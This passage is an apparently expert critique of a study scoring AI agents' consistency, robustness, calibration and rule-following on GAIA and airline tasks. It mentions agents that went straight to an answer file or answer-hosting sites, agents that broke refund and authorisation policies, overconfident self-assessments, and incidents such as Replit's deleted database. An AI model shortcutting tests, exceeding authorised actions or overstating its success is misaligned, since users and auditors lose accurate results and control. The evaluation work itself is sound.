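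Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and interpret it as a basic limitation in how agents plan. Their evidence for this is weak, because the scores for the mix of actions and for their order would differ even if order played no part. If one run searches the web twice and opens one page, and another searches once and opens two, the runs differ only in their mix of actions, yet they score about 0.92 for mix and 0.67 for order. The team also acknowledges that an agent can serve the customer equally well whether it reads the policy first or third. Changes in order mainly harm auditors, who have to check a different procedure each time.

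We wouldn't expect this pattern just from knowing that an agent predicts the next token, because an agent that draws its tokens at random could vary as easily in which actions it takes as in the order it takes them.

Costs varied too, especially on GAIA, where GPT-5.5's resource score was 0.61. This score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of things like cost and time, divided by their average. A score of 0.61 means v is about 0.5, so repeating a question could easily cost half as much again. On the airline tasks, v was about 0.17.

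### Typos, timeouts and renamed fields

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. GPT-5.2's score of 0.87 for rewording means it succeeded 13% less often when the customer's request was worded differently.

GPT-4o wrote the new wordings as if someone had typed them in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations and no capital letters. The new wordings usually hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its successes on GAIA, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few tools to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action, while on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search.

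This sensitivity to wording fits the next-token description better than the study's other findings do because, as Højer pointed out, the training loss doesn't require a model to treat two wordings alike. But we can't predict from the description that performance will drop more on GAIA than on τ-bench, or that the drop will shrink from one model to the next.

The rewordings also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A reworded version says the tower is in France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other rewordings may have left out a detail the agent needed. Nobody tested people on both versions, so we don't know how much of the drop in performance a human assistant would have avoided.

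Most agents coped far better with broken tools. When the team made tools time out, report server errors or return incomplete data, most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The main exception was GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which lost 38% of its successes on GAIA. Format changes, such as renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, also did little harm.

Failed tools generally disrupted agents less than typos did. This counts against a crude version of the next-token view, in which agents depend on continuing familiar text, because we might then expect failed tools to disrupt them more. A more careful version could explain the result, because programmers' logs contain many timeouts followed by another attempt, and a model could have learned from them to try again.

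The fault test was also easier than it sounds. The team injected faults into 20% of calls, but in the code printed in the paper, the program around the agent retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls, and an agent that made ten calls would have an 81% chance of seeing none. A score of 1.00 on this test doesn't show how the agent would cope if a company's booking system went down for an hour.

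### Does an agent know when it has failed?

An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if it reports which results to check. Air Canada's chatbot gave no such warning when it told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia held the company responsible for what its chatbot wrote and ordered it to pay damages.

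Two of the scores measure different parts of this ability. Calibration compares an agent's average confidence with its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports about 70% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which 30% of its work to check. If another agent's confidence is always too high but is higher for successes, a company could still accept the most confident half of its work and send the rest to a person. The Brier score combines both measures and is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

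Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Part of the improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. An agent that claimed to be 100% confident every time would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it solved more tasks even though it had learned nothing about its own mistakes. We can therefore compare each model's calibration on GAIA with its accuracy, using the names on the dashboard's Google page to identify the Gemini models:

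| Model on GAIA | Accuracy, and the calibration of an agent that always claims certainty | Actual calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was no better calibrated than an agent that is always certain, and its confidence was only a little better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash got far fewer answers right but was much better at telling which of its answers were right. GPT-5.5's calibration can't be explained in this way. The paper singles out Claude Opus 4.5 as especially well calibrated on GAIA, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be underconfident.

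Discrimination may be getting harder as models improve. A weak agent often fails with obvious errors, such as a page that won't load or code that crashes. A better agent gets past those problems, so a larger share of its remaining failures occur when everything seemed to go well. The study didn't test this explanation, and GPT-5.5's score of 0.76 shows that more accurate models don't always get worse at discrimination.

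On the airline tasks, most models remained badly overconfident. For most of them, sending the least confident results to a person would have worked no better than sending results picked at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Knowing that models were trained to predict the next token helps us little here. That training tends to make base models well calibrated about the next token (see the section on guessing), but the team asked agents to judge a whole task they had just finished.

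### Rules and refunds

For the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether the agent had verified the customer's identity, charged and refunded the right amounts, protected other customers' data, made only authorised changes and resisted pressure to make exceptions to the policy. Breaking a rule counted even if it did no harm, so an agent that skipped the identity check would lose marks even if the caller was the account holder.

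Models improved at following these rules more than at almost anything else. Assuming there were 78 runs, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 and GPT-5.5 in 5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest model doesn't always follow rules best, though. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, by Toloka, which sells AI evaluations, reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with written policies, including when it had to succeed repeatedly. Toloka tested the two models at different times, so changes in OpenAI's service could have contributed to the difference.

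The violations that remained in the Princeton study were hardly any milder. Each violation is weighted 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the mildness score is 1 minus the average weight. The average weight was 0.6 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. The categories are also lenient, because the team counted severity ratings of 6 to 8 out of 10 as medium when it calculated the scores. GPT-4o, which assigned the ratings, had been given instructions that described 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example.

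The team left safety out of its overall reliability score so that good averages wouldn't hide rare disasters. But 26 tasks are too few to detect them. An agent that made a catastrophic mistake in one run out of 26, on average, would have about a 5% chance of getting through 78 runs without one. In aviation, one of the fields the team drew on, the target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

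### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that reliability rose only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose a lot. The team had said the same of 14 models in *New Paper* (2026), its announcement of an earlier draft, and kept the conclusion after it added newer models and corrected the consistency formula. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. These are the averages over both sets of tasks:

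| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The overall score rose only slightly, but its components changed by very different amounts. Robustness had little room to improve, because the weak model already scored 0.92. Consistency didn't change, though the older model's score came largely from failing repeatedly. Predictability almost doubled. Comparing the 0.15 rise in reliability with the 54-point rise in the success rate is also misleading. Reliability's shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16, while the failure rate fell by about two thirds. Reliability did improve more slowly, but the difference is smaller than the team's summary suggests.

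Rabanser and colleagues argue that these measures are needed as long as agents still fail, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to their users. They accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could safely claim certainty. But they say that no current agent is close to this on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making the tests harder as agents improve.

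The formula for consistency supports both sides. An agent with 80% accuracy can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so we can infer little about its consistency from its accuracy. But the minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Higher accuracy also improves the calibration of an overconfident agent. The team describes its measures as independent of accuracy, which isn't quite right. The dashboard does support the team's reply, however, because the agent with the highest reliability score, 0.87, had 74.6% accuracy, while three agents with 79% or 80% accuracy had slightly lower reliability scores.

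The next-token description can't explain why some kinds of reliability improved so much more than others, because it applies equally to all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it. Outcome training might also explain some of the pattern. If the reward is one point for each success, the steady agent and the erratic agent both average 0.8 points per attempt, so the reward doesn't favour steadiness for its own sake. The agent also gets no points for knowing which attempts failed.

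### How far the results apply

Two sets of tasks can't represent everything companies ask agents to do. The team also had to repair both sets. In GAIA, the agents could reach a file containing the answers, and many went straight to websites that hosted them. The team blocked these routes before producing its final scores. It also fixed a fault that had made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Such a fault lowers an agent's accuracy but makes it look perfectly consistent on the affected tasks.

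Rabanser and colleagues write that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures, including Replit's deleted database and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They based this on descriptions of the incidents after the fact and didn't test those systems. Using GPT-4o to look for violations adds another uncertainty, since it is much less capable than some of the agents it judged.

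The team also tested each set of tasks with only one harness, and the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from the same group, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the CORE-Bench Hard test when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 42% and 33% in two other harnesses. The 33% came from the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness, which the team also used for GAIA. These are accuracy scores, and nobody has published the twelve reliability scores for one model in several harnesses. A company can't assume that the dashboard's scores will hold for its own agent, even if it uses one of the 15 models.
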